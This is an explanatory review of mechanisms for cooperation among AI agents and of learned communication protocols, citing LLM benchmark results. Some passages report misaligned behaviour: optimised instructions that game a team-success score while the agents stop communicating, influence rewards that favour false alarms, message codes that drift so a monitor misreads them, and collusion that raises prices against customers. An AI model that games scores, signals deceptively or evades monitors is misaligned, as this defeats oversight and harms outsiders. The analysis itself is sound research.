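If one car goes, the other does best by yielding, so there are two equilibria in which exactly one car goes. The total payoff in each is 9. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each car yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then gives an average payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, and going gives 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so neither car gains by changing that probability. The average total payoff is 9.33, but the cars crash one time in nine.

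Now suppose a mediator chooses "both yield" with probability 1/2, and each of the two outcomes in which one car goes with probability 1/4. It tells each car only its own action. A car told to go knows the other will yield, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. A car told to yield can infer that the other was also told to yield with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. This is the same probability as in the mixed equilibrium, so going and yielding have equal expected payoffs and the car has no reason to disobey. The expected total rises to 10.5, and the cars never crash.

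If both cars always yielded, the total would be 12, but no advice can achieve this. If the mediator chooses "both yield" more than half the time, a car told to yield does better on average by going, because the other car is likely enough to yield.

Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 under the name of correlated equilibrium. A probability distribution μ over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent *i*, every action *aᵢ* that the mediator might recommend and every alternative *aᵢ′*,

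$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr]\;\ge\;0$$

Here *a₋ᵢ* stands for the other agents' actions and *uᵢ* for agent *i*'s payoff. The condition means that no agent expects to gain by disobeying any advice it might receive.

The advice has to stay private. If both cars could read the whole recommendation, each would go whenever it saw "both yield". Public advice can only switch the cars between Nash equilibria, and the best of those has a total of 9.33. A leak between the two channels would therefore eliminate the entire gain.

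Learning agents can also end up with correlated actions without a mediator, because they adapt to the same history. Garrido-Merchán cautions that the result may be weaker than a correlated equilibrium. Many learning rules ensure only that an agent does at least as well in the long run as it would have with the best fixed action. Self-play between such learners leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by ignoring all recommendations, though it might gain by disobeying a particular one after hearing it. In chicken, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same because each car has only two actions.

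### Advice based on reports

A mediator can do more if the agents first tell it what they know, but they need a reason to report truthfully. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the concept of communication equilibrium in the 1980s. In such an equilibrium, no agent gains by misreporting, disobeying the mediator's advice, or both.

Suppose two agents share a machine with an early slot and a late slot, and both get nothing if they pick the same one. Each agent's job is urgent or routine with equal probability, and only that agent knows which. The early slot is worth 3 for an urgent job and 2 for a routine one, while the late slot is worth 1 for either. The mediator asks each agent which kind of job it has. If only one reports an urgent job, that agent gets the early slot, and if the reports match, the mediator tosses a coin.

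An agent always does better by obeying the mediator, since the other slot is already taken, but it can gain by lying about its urgency. If its partner is honest, an agent with a routine job gets 1.25 on average by telling the truth and 1.75 by claiming urgency. Both agents will therefore claim urgency, and the mediator will have to assign the slots at random.

The operator can fix this by making the late slot longer, so that a routine job gains 3 from it. An agent with a routine job now gets 2.75 from telling the truth and 2.25 from lying. An agent with an urgent job also does better by telling the truth (2.5 against 1.5), because a longer slot does not help a job that misses its deadline. The operator must know enough about the jobs to offer options that suit them differently, but it does not have to detect lies.

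### A mediator that acts

Advice cannot resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent told to cooperate gains a point by defecting, whatever the other agent was told. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes correlated advice and cheap talk from its list of cooperation mechanisms.

A mediator can succeed if agents can let it act for them. Suppose its published rule is to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. These are A's payoffs:

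| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting and is better when B also delegates, so it is weakly dominant. If both delegate, each gets 2. Because the rule punishes an agent that stays outside, A can safely delegate without trusting B. A mediator that cooperated for a lone delegator would remove this protection, and defecting would again be the best choice.

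However, delegation is only weakly dominant. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In some other games, no mediator of this kind can make delegation weakly dominant, and an agent will delegate only if it expects the others to.

### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the agents. Suppose a lone defector must pay an amount *t* to the agent that cooperated.

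| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **A defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A prefers to cooperate when 2 is greater than 3 − *t*. If B defects, A prefers to cooperate when *t* is greater than 1. Both conditions hold for any *t* above 1, so cooperation is then strictly dominant. No money changes hands if both agents cooperate.

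Both agents also have reason to sign, because a signed contract leads to 2 each, while if either refuses, they play the original game and get 1 each. The joint signature matters because cooperation fails in the prisoner's dilemma if each agent can only commit to payments unilaterally, according to work by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

Contracts can also redistribute payoffs in ways that the other mechanisms cannot. An agent may sign a contract that leaves it slightly better off and gives its partner nearly all of the gain.

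### Repeated play

Agents that meet again can reward and punish each other without a third party. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability δ that they will play another. Under a strategy known as grim trigger, an agent cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. If both agents use it, continued cooperation gives each a total of 2/(1 − δ) on average. An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if

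$$\frac{2}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;3+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ge\frac{1}{2}$$

At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. Cooperation depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, so neither would lose anything later by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

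Grim trigger is simple to analyse, but a single mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action, so cooperation can resume if a partner that defected cooperates again. It did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980.

### Reputation

If agents keep changing partners, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Later partners can still punish the defector if they can see its record. A first-order record shows what an agent did. A higher-order record also shows who its partner was, what that partner had done before, and so on.

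Suppose Ann defects against Bob, who has always cooperated. Carl meets Ann next, sees her record and defects to punish her. Dana then meets Carl. A first-order record shows her only that Carl defected, so she may punish him, and whoever meets her next may punish her. If agents expect this, they will hesitate to punish anyone, and defectors will go unpunished. A higher-order record shows Dana that Carl defected against a defector, so she can cooperate with him.

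Tewolde and colleagues formalise Dana's reasoning as a labelling rule. Every agent starts as "good" and becomes "bad" if it defects when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and punishing a bad partner does not affect the punisher's label. In their version, a bad agent never becomes good again. This works for a proof that assumes agents make no mistakes, but if agents sometimes defected by mistake, more of them would become permanently bad over time and cooperation would decline.

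### A comparison using language models

All these mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if all agents prefer some joint action to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, they can obtain that joint action's payoffs in equilibrium under mediation, contracts, repetition or higher-order reputation. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further play. The equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, so carrying out a threat is in an agent's interest. First-order reputation satisfies only a weaker version of the theorem, in which threats need not be credible. However, universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

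The researchers tested six LLM agents on four dilemmas. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The last column below gives the continuation probability that grim trigger needs, calculated from the published payoffs.

| Game | Choice | All defect | All cooperate | Least δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | As above | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
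| Public Goods (three players) | Keep 1 point, or add it to a pool that grows by half and is split equally | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Name a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices pay both agents that price. Otherwise the lower bidder gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Trust Game | One agent decides whether to invest more, and the other whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 | 0.625 |

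The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. Every combination of models played every game under every mechanism three times, except that the reputation tests matched partners at random. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, the models were told that another round would follow with probability 0.8, and they saw the last three rounds.

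For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a mediator or a contract. A mediator specified which action to play for each possible number of delegating agents, and a contract attached a payment or a charge to each action. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. Agents could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or to sign the winning contract.

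The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation.

| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | First-order reputation | Higher-order reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public Goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
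| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. All the mechanisms helped on average, but their ranking depends on the game. Contracts lead mediation by 0.40 in Public Goods and by almost nothing elsewhere, and repetition beats both in the Trust Game. The comparison covers only four games, so a fifth could easily change the order of the top two.

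The averages also don't show how gains differed between models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, so some of its points must have come from other agents. Claude scored 0.56, mostly because of Public Goods, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Its Public Goods score varied widely between the three repeats. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

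### What happens when successful models spread

Operators will probably copy agents that earn more and drop those that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues modelled this using replicator dynamics, a rule under which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. If *xᵢ* is the share of model *i* and *fᵢ(x)* is its average payoff against the current population, then each step changes the shares to

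$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{\eta f_i(x)}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{\eta f_j(x)}}$$

The researchers started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps with η = 0.1. Over that run, a constant lead of 0.1 would multiply the ratio of a model's share to its rival's by about 22,000, so even small advantages decide the result.

Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. The score rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediation or contracts. The researchers did not calculate this change for reputation, because partners change under that mechanism and so there is no payoff for each pairing of models.

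This is good evidence that selection for individual profit need not destroy cooperation. It is weaker evidence about mixed populations, because selection can eliminate some of the models. In the Traveler's Dilemma with repetition, the final population earned the full 5 points, but only Gemini with reasoning earned as much against that population in all three runs. The other models averaged between 2.7 and 4.2. The final population's high score came largely from compatible models playing each other after the rest had disappeared. On a platform whose users keep bringing different agents, results should be closer to the original averages.

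### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use this to make a good decision. Once a good contract is in force, cooperation is the best action whatever the others do. Under reputation, an agent has to interpret records, predict how others will interpret its own record, and rely on them sharing its idea of fair punishment. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the agents' reasoning, and it found uncertainty about other players in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

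The size of the incentive does not explain the differences between games. Of the four dilemmas, the Trust Game requires the highest continuation probability for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, yet repetition worked best there. The Traveler's Dilemma requires a probability of only 0.25 and had one of the lowest scores. Part of the difference arises because several models defected in the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and Public Goods.

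Higher-order records, which are meant to prevent misdirected punishment, led to less cooperation than first-order records in all four games. The models received them as nested lists of partners, partners' partners and so on, which may have been too cluttered to use. The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record, so they did little to reward cooperation.

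In extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when the chance of another round (δ) was lower, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The scoring method may explain this. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the chance that play would have reached it, so the first round makes up about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but only a little over 10% at δ = 0.9. If cooperation declines after the first round, a lower δ raises the score even when the agents behave identically. Only the first-order version showed a steady rise in cooperation as δ fell.

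The comparison also gave mediation and contracts an advantage, because agents could propose a rule and vote on it, so one good proposal could help the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Under repetition and reputation, agents had no channel for agreeing on a strategy. Tewolde acknowledges that the results rank particular implementations, and that reputation might do better if agents could first settle on a shared norm. Testing this would show how much of the gap comes from the mechanism and how much from the chance to negotiate.

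Even with good rules, the weaker models GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised "to stay unpredictable". In a separate stag hunt, the two models each averaged about 3.5 out of 5 with contracts, compared with 4.6 and 4.8 with mediation.

### Who enforces the rules

In CoopEval, the simulator paid out every signed contract automatically. A real contract needs an enforcer that can observe the actions, decide whether an agent broke the terms, and collect payment. If the enforcer catches a defection with probability *p* and never accuses an honest agent, the expected transfer is *pt*, so *t* must be greater than 1/*p*. An enforcer that catches half of all defections needs a transfer above 2. The agent must also be able to pay the transfer, which a platform could ensure by holding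 a deposit.

A mediator doesn't need to collect payments, but agents have to trust it to follow its published rule, and it gains control over everyone who delegates to it. A Byzantine mediator could cooperate on behalf of one agent and defect on behalf of the other. Repetition requires no outside authority, which makes its high score after selection more impressive. But repetition and reputation both require agents to recognise each other, so an agent that can return under a new name avoids the consequences of its past behaviour.

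### When cooperation harms outsiders

The theorem and the scores cover only the agents in the game, so they leave out any harm to outsiders. In the background story of the Traveler's Dilemma, one of the CoopEval games, the agents are two sellers setting prices, and the "cooperative" outcome is that both charge the maximum, which customers would call price fixing. Mediation and contracts raised the score in this game from 0.06 to about 0.7. This shows that the mechanisms can sustain such an agreement, but not that the models would knowingly collude against customers, because the models saw only numbers and neutral labels.

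Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, and Tewolde proposes that evaluators check who benefits from cooperation and who is made worse off by it. He also suggests publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, modelled on the documents that AI companies release with their models. The card would list the mechanism's requirements, guarantees and performance, and the safety failures that testers observed. Contracts and public mediators have an advantage over repetition here because they leave written terms that a supervisor can inspect.

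### When nobody can see the effort

A contract can only reward actions that someone can observe. Useful actions, such as checking a fact that another agent will need, are often hidden. Economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard. An agent does the work itself but receives only part of the benefit, so it may do too little.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game around this problem. Each of two agents has a case with several options of known value. One option in each case is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or query its partner's case, which reduces its reward by *k*. If it queries, it can post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Both agents then choose an option. Each gets 0.15 for choosing its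 own best safe option, plus 0.50 if both do so.

In the main version, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, so an agent without a warning will tend to choose it. The payoffs in the table assume this, and also that agents pass on what they learn and use the warnings they receive.

| Query cost | Both query | Neither queries | Only one queries: querier | Only one queries: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
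| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

At the standard cost of 0.10, the game is a stag hunt. Querying is the best response to a partner that queries, but it is worth the risk only if an agent is at least 90% sure that its partner will query. At costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents do better if both query than if neither does, but each gains by leaving the work to its partner.

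Dividing the team reward differently cannot solve this dilemma. Querying is worthwhile for an agent only if its share of the reward, α, is at least 0.35 + *k*. At a cost of 0.20, each agent would need 55% of the reward, so the shares would add up to more than 100%. This is an example of Bengt Holmström's 1982 proof that no sharing rule generally leads to efficient effort when effort is hidden and the agents' payments must add up to exactly what the team produces. A designer has to monitor the effort, impose penalties, or bring in someone who can absorb the difference between the payments and what the team produces.

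To test whether models respond to these incentives, Malenfant scripted the partner and varied the cost and the model's share, collecting 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to querying at almost exactly the share the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. They sometimes gave protecting the other agent from the unsafe option as a reason. Following incentives closely can therefore reduce safety, because a model like Sol will skip a safety check when its share of the reward is too small.

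A model's willingness to help in a scripted choice poorly predicted its behaviour in the complete game, where it had to carry out the whole exchange. Fable queried only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any cost. Sol still queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, twice the level at which mutual querying stops being an equilibrium. The overall score in this version averages over both agents, which may have encouraged Sol to consider the team.

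At the standard cost, over 45 episodes per model, Sol's team succeeded in every episode, Opus's in 77.8%, Muse Spark 1.1's in 22.2% and Fable's in none. Fewer than half of the outputs from Muse and Fable followed the required format, so incentives don't explain all of their failures. Other models queried, the step that carried the cost, but then failed to pass on information. Gemma-2-2B queried 77.8% of the time but successfully passed on information only 9.2% of the time.

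### Success without communication

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. GEPA had produced instructions to choose the second most valuable option, which worked because the most valuable option was always unsafe. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%. When he reversed it, so that the least valuable option was unsafe, success fell to zero. An evaluator who looked only at the original score would have concluded that the agents communicated perfectly, even though they had almost stopped communicating.

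To prevent this shortcut, Malenfant developed a training method called CREDIT. It presents situations that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based only on visible features can solve them all. A query earns credit only if, in every situation, it leads to a better result than the best alternative without a query. With instructions from CREDIT, Muse and Opus always queried, passed on the warning and succeeded in all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time in the original version but succeeded in only 42.2% of episodes, mainly because it failed to pass on or use what it learned.

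The new instructions also made some agents ask when they no longer needed to. In the reversed version, an agent can safely choose the most valuable option without a warning. Opus still paid for a query every time, and none of the queries improved the result.

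## Communication protocols learned by training

Agents that learn a protocol start with symbols or numbers that have no meaning. Training gives them one rule for turning observations into messages and another for turning messages into actions. With a mediator or a contract, by contrast, the designer decides in advance what each message means.

### One training step

Garrido-Merchán's smallest example has a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely. The listener can't see the state and has to choose action A or B. Both get 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without a channel, the listener can only guess, so the average payoff is 0.5. With a channel that carries one of two symbols, X or Y, the pair can average 1.

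Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. A training step might go like this:

1. The speaker observes state A.
2. It happens to choose the symbol X.
3. The channel delivers X to the listener.
4. The listener happens to choose action A.
5. Both agents receive a reward of 1.
6. The learning algorithm makes both choices more likely in the same circumstances.

With a common update rule (a learning rate of 1, and rewards measured against an average of 0.5), the speaker's probability of sending X in state A rises from 50% to 56%, as does the listener's probability of choosing A after X. In state A, X now succeeds 56% of the time and Y 50%. In state B, X succeeds only 44% of the time, so the speaker does better with Y. A lucky guess has given the pair a slight reason to use X for A and Y for B, which further training can turn into a code.

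If the listener had chosen B in step 4, the reward would have been 0, and the speaker's probability of sending X in state A would have fallen to 44%, even though nothing was wrong with the symbol. Foerster, Assael and colleagues identified this as a central difficulty in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A useful message earns a reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the speaker learns to stop sending it.

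### Passing the listener's error back to the speaker

Foerster and colleagues compared two training methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is treated as another action. Each agent's neural network estimates the future reward of every available action and message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates. The sender learns how useful its messages are only from the rewards that follow.

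In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the speaker's message during training is a continuous number that feeds directly into the listener's network. The algorithm can therefore calculate how the listener's prediction error would change if the message were slightly higher or lower. It uses this rate of change, called a gradient, to adjust the speaker's network.

A small game shows why this helps. The speaker sees a bit *s₁*, the listener sees a bit *s₂* and chooses an action *a* of 0 or 1, and the reward is

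$$r=(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a}$$

As long as the listener's actions ignore the message, every message earns 0 on average. RIAL's speaker then has nothing to learn from. Now suppose that the listener's estimate of the reward happens to depend slightly on the message *m*, as *Q* = *w*(*s₂*, *a*)·*m* with small weights *w*. The gradient of the listener's squared error is approximately

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}(Q-r)^2\;\approx\;-2\,(-1)^{s_1}\,\bigl[(-1)^{s_2+a}\,w(s_2,a)\bigr]$$

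The bracket's average over *s₂* and *a* does not depend on *s₁*, and with random starting weights it is almost never exactly zero. DIAL therefore pushes the message one way when *s₁* is 0 and the other way when *s₁* is 1, so the speaker begins to reveal its bit.

The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. One task was a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by setting a light switch. Any prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has visited, which earns a reward of 1 if true and −1 if false. With three prisoners, all versions of RIAL and DIAL found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, where a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies, RIAL did no better than agents without a channel unless the agents shared one network. In another task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name its partner's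 digit after the two exchanged one bit per step. Each agent received four bits before it had to answer, enough for 16 codes. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed.

DIAL needs access to every agent's network during training. Agents send real numbers in training but only bits afterwards. A speaker could therefore learn to give 0.6 and 0.9 different meanings, but the deployed channel would turn both into 1. Foerster and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the messages in training. Only widely separated values can be told apart through the noise, so the speaker learns to send values near the two extremes.

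### Many speakers on one channel

With more than two agents, each listener has to combine several messages. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, used an average in their system, CommNet. Each agent *j* has an internal vector *hⱼ*, and it receives the mean of the vectors of the other *J* − 1 agents:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}h_{j'}$$

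The agent combines *cⱼ* with its own vector, and the exchange can repeat before any agent acts. Agents can join or leave because the formula works for any number of them.

In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, and each knew only its own identity. With CommNet trained by reinforcement learning, the agents pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for the version without communication. That version is a weak baseline, because agents choosing at random would pull 67% of the levers on average.

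In a second test, simulated cars crossed a junction, and any collision within 40 steps counted as a failure. With the best type of network, CommNet reduced the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. With four connected junctions, the rate fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%, and results varied by about 6 percentage points between training runs. When the cars could not see one another, CommNet succeeded about 90% of the time. Training penalized both collisions and delay, so the agents could trade one against the other, whereas a hard safety limit would rule collisions out.

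Averaging messages can hide which agent sent what. If one car's vector contains +1 and another's −1, the mean is 0, as it would be if both contained 0. *TarMAC* (2018) addresses this by having each sender attach a signature, a short vector describing what its message is about. Each receiver produces a query vector describing what it needs and gives more weight to messages whose signatures match the query. For example, if three messages have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, the usual weighting formula gives the first about 79% of the weight and each of the others about 11%. In one demonstration, four agents searched for coloured squares. When the fourth was standing on red, the two agents looking for red put most weight on its messages. Because the targeting happens at the receiver, every agent still gets every message, so TarMAC does not keep anything private.

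Other systems learn when to send messages. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes several of them. In IC3Net, each agent has a learned gate that sends its message to everyone or to no one. SchedNet selects a limited number of agents to broadcast so that they don't overload a shared channel. TMC blocks messages that resemble recent ones, and receivers reuse the last message they stored. This saves bandwidth but makes a partner's silence harder to interpret.

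Recent work keeps these elements but puts more emphasis on sending less. In *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues argue that designers should value a message by how much it helps the task rather than how accurately it reproduces the sender's data. They cite a drone-control study in which filtering out redundant commands cut transmissions by more than 60% while keeping control effective. They also observe that the field often treats safety-critical uses as secondary. That matters because a filter trained on average performance may drop a rarely needed warning.

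### Testing whether agents communicate

A higher score after adding a channel does not prove that agents are communicating. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that the channel also enlarges the network, and the extra capacity can help agents learn even if they never use it to communicate. Switching the channel off after training is no better a test, because the network has never seen an empty channel and may fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. Agents can also coordinate without relying on messages, as Muse Spark did in Malenfant's game, where it succeeded every time but almost never queried its partner.

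Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions that are both necessary for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to its observations or actions. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent would change its behaviour.

To test for signalling, suppose an evaluator records 100 rounds of the two-state game:

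| | Speaker sends X | Speaker sends Y |
|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 45 | 5 |
| **State B** | 5 | 45 |

The mutual information between state *s* and message *m* measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I=\sum_{s,m}p(s,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,m)}{p(s)\,p(m)}$$

Here it is 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1, so the speaker is signalling.

To test whether the listener responds to a message, the evaluator must replace the message and keep everything else fixed. If the listener chooses action A 60% of the time after both X and Y, the signals in the table have no influence on its choice. If it chooses A 95% of the time after X and 5% after Y, the same formula, applied to messages and actions, gives an influence of 0.71 bits.

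A message's influence on the listener may not show up in records of which actions follow which messages. Suppose the right response to message X is action A in half of the games and B in the other half, depending on payoffs that both agents can see, and the right response to Y is always the other action. A listener that always responds correctly will choose A half the time after either message. The records will show no relationship between messages and actions, although the message determines the choice in every game. Lowe and colleagues therefore calculate the influence separately within each game, in a measure they call the causal influence of communication.

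These tests were run on pairs of agents that exchanged messages and then played games with randomly drawn payoffs. The table shows how much each message revealed about the sender's own next action.

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random messages instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
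| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents appeared to announce their actions even when no other agent could receive the messages, so the signalling can't have developed because it was useful. When messages were delivered normally, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Messages were related to actions because both came from the same internal layer of the network. Training had organised that layer by the action the agent was about to take, so even an untrained message output reflected that action. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, the relationship nearly vanished in two of the three sizes and fell by about three quarters in the third. The listeners had little to gain from the messages anyway, because they could predict the other agent's action about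 as well from the payoffs.

A human supervisor could still use these messages to predict what the sender will do. But they would mislead a supervisor trying to explain why the other agent acted, and blocking them to stop unwanted coordination would have no effect.

### Rewards for influencing others

If agents ignore a channel, one remedy is to pay speakers for having an effect. Jaques and colleagues developed this approach in 2019. The speaker's reward for a message *m* becomes

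$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+\beta\sum_a p(a\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}$$

where *p*(*a* | *m*) is the probability of the listener's action *a* after that message, *p*(*a*) is its average over the messages the speaker might have sent, and β sets the size of the bonus. Lowe and colleagues report that agents trained this way performed better in several settings.

The bonus amplifies an early, accidental response by the listener, which makes a useful code more likely to develop, but it does not eliminate babbling. Garrido-Merchán notes that if the listener ignores all messages, each one has zero influence, so the speaker still has no reason to prefer any of them.

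The influence bonus also changes the speaker's incentives, and a speaker can influence a listener without being honest. In the two-state game, a listener that trusts the code responds just as strongly to a false message as to a true one, so both receive the same bonus. When alarms are rare, the bonus can even favor false messages. Suppose a listener evacuates a building 90% of the time after an alarm and 10% of the time otherwise, and the speaker currently sounds the alarm in 10% of rounds. The influence term is then 1.79 bits for an alarm and 0.04 bits for silence. A speaker rewarded for influence therefore has an incentive to raise false alarms, and if the listener keeps responding in the same way, this incentive disappears only when the alarm sounds in half of the rounds. A designer who uses such a bonus should remove it before the final stage of training and then check that the messages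 are still accurate.

### New partners, drift and conflicting rewards

The two-state game has two perfect codes: X for A and Y for B, or the reverse. A training run is equally likely to end with either, so if an evaluator pairs a speaker from one run with a listener from another, their codes match half the time. The average payoff is 0.5, the same as with no channel, but a listener with the wrong code is confidently wrong every time, rather than half the time as it would be if it guessed. With ten states and ten symbols, there are more than 3.6 million perfect codes, and two chosen at random agree on only one of the ten states on average.

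*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) prevents agents from settling on fixed codes by randomising the channel during training. If the channel swapped X and Y at random before each episode, no fixed code would earn more than 0.5. The agents would have to establish a code at the start of each meeting. For example, the speaker could send a symbol while both agents can see the state. This takes time and some shared experience, so it suits long interactions better than a single urgent warning. The paper also treats positive listening as a weak requirement, since any change in behaviour satisfies it, and adds a stricter version based on sensitivity to the message.

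A code can also drift after people have learned to read it, because the reward depends only on whether the speaker and listener agree with each other. If both gradually swap the meanings of X and Y during further training, their reward can return to 1 while a monitor using the old codebook misreads every message. The task score will not reveal this error, so supervisors have to check the codebook against fresh recordings after every update, or freeze the agents' networks once they have checked it.

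Communication can also fail when agents' rewards conflict. Most of the systems above assume that all agents share one reward. DIAL depends on this because it adjusts the speaker to reduce the listener's errors. If the speaker would benefit from those errors, DIAL trains it against its own interest, and a speaker that later learns from its own reward will stop being informative. Garrido-Merchán relates the decline of such methods under diverging rewards to Crawford and Sobel's limit on how much a biased sender can convey. A wider channel does not raise this limit. Zhu and colleagues describe IC3Net experiments in which agents could also communicate with their opponents, and the opponents eventually learned to stay silent to avoid exploitation.

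### Grounding messages in human language

People can work out a protocol by observation when the channel is very small. Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes of the three-prisoner riddle and summarised DIAL's code as a short decision tree, in which the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. Vectors of a hundred numbers are much harder to interpret. In *Emergent Communication with World Models (2020)*, the listener has a model of its surroundings, and a decoder helps people interpret a message by turning the listener's resulting belief into a picture, such as the end of a left-hand corridor. The picture shows how the listener interprets the message, which may differ from what the speaker observed.

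Another approach is to shape the messages towards human language during training. Li and colleagues did this in *Language Grounded Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-Interpretable Communication* (2024), using predator-prey and search-and-rescue tasks. They collected messages that LLM agents wrote in these tasks and converted each sentence into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The learning agents then had two goals, to complete the task and to send vectors close to the embedding of what an LLM agent would have written in the same situation. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

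$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\bigl[1-\cos(m,e)\bigr]$$

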